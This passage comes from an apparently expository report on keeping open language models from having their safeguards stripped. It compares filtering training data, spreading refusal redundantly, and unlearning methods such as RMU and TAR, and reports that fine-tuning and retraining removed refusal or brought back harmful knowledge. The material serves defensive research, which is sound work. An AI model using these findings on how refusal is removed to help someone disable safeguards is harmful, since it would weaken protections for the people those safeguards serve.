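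Filtering makes retraining harder but not impossible, since an adversary who has the missing texts can always add them. A capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from related subjects, or read it in a document that the user supplies. Filtering suits dangers that depend on specialized facts, but not hate speech or threatening letters, which take little more than the fluent language that every developer wants the model to learn. The developer also has to decide what to leave out before pretraining begins, and correcting a mistake later could mean training the model again.

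### Spreading refusal or removing the ability

The evidence supports two design approaches. One is to spread refusal so widely through the model that it doesn't depend on any small part. The other is to remove the model's ability to produce harm, so that it can do less harm if its refusal is disabled.

Spreading refusal is the better-supported defense against the first two threats. It reduces utility relatively little and applies to every kind of request the model has learned to refuse. But because of results like DSA's in Qwen, a developer has to build redundancy in directions as well as neurons, and check both. Its protection against retraining has only theoretical support so far. The experiments on freezing safety-critical weights give reason to doubt it, since fine-tuning removed refusal even when most of the model could not change.

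Removing a model's harmful abilities directly targets what an adversary wants, but many methods only hide those abilities. The knowledge that RMU targeted returned after retraining, and the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned also gave harmful answers again. TAR kept much more of its protection, but it reduced general ability by more than most developers would accept. Filtering the training data avoids hidden knowledge for the subjects it can cover.

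A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data and then give it redundant refusal training. The refusal training would protect against deletion and suppression across all subjects, and the filtering would leave less knowledge to recover in the most dangerous ones. TAR can start from any existing safeguard, including a redundant one, but no one has tested whether its simulated retraining would preserve the redundancy or wear it away.
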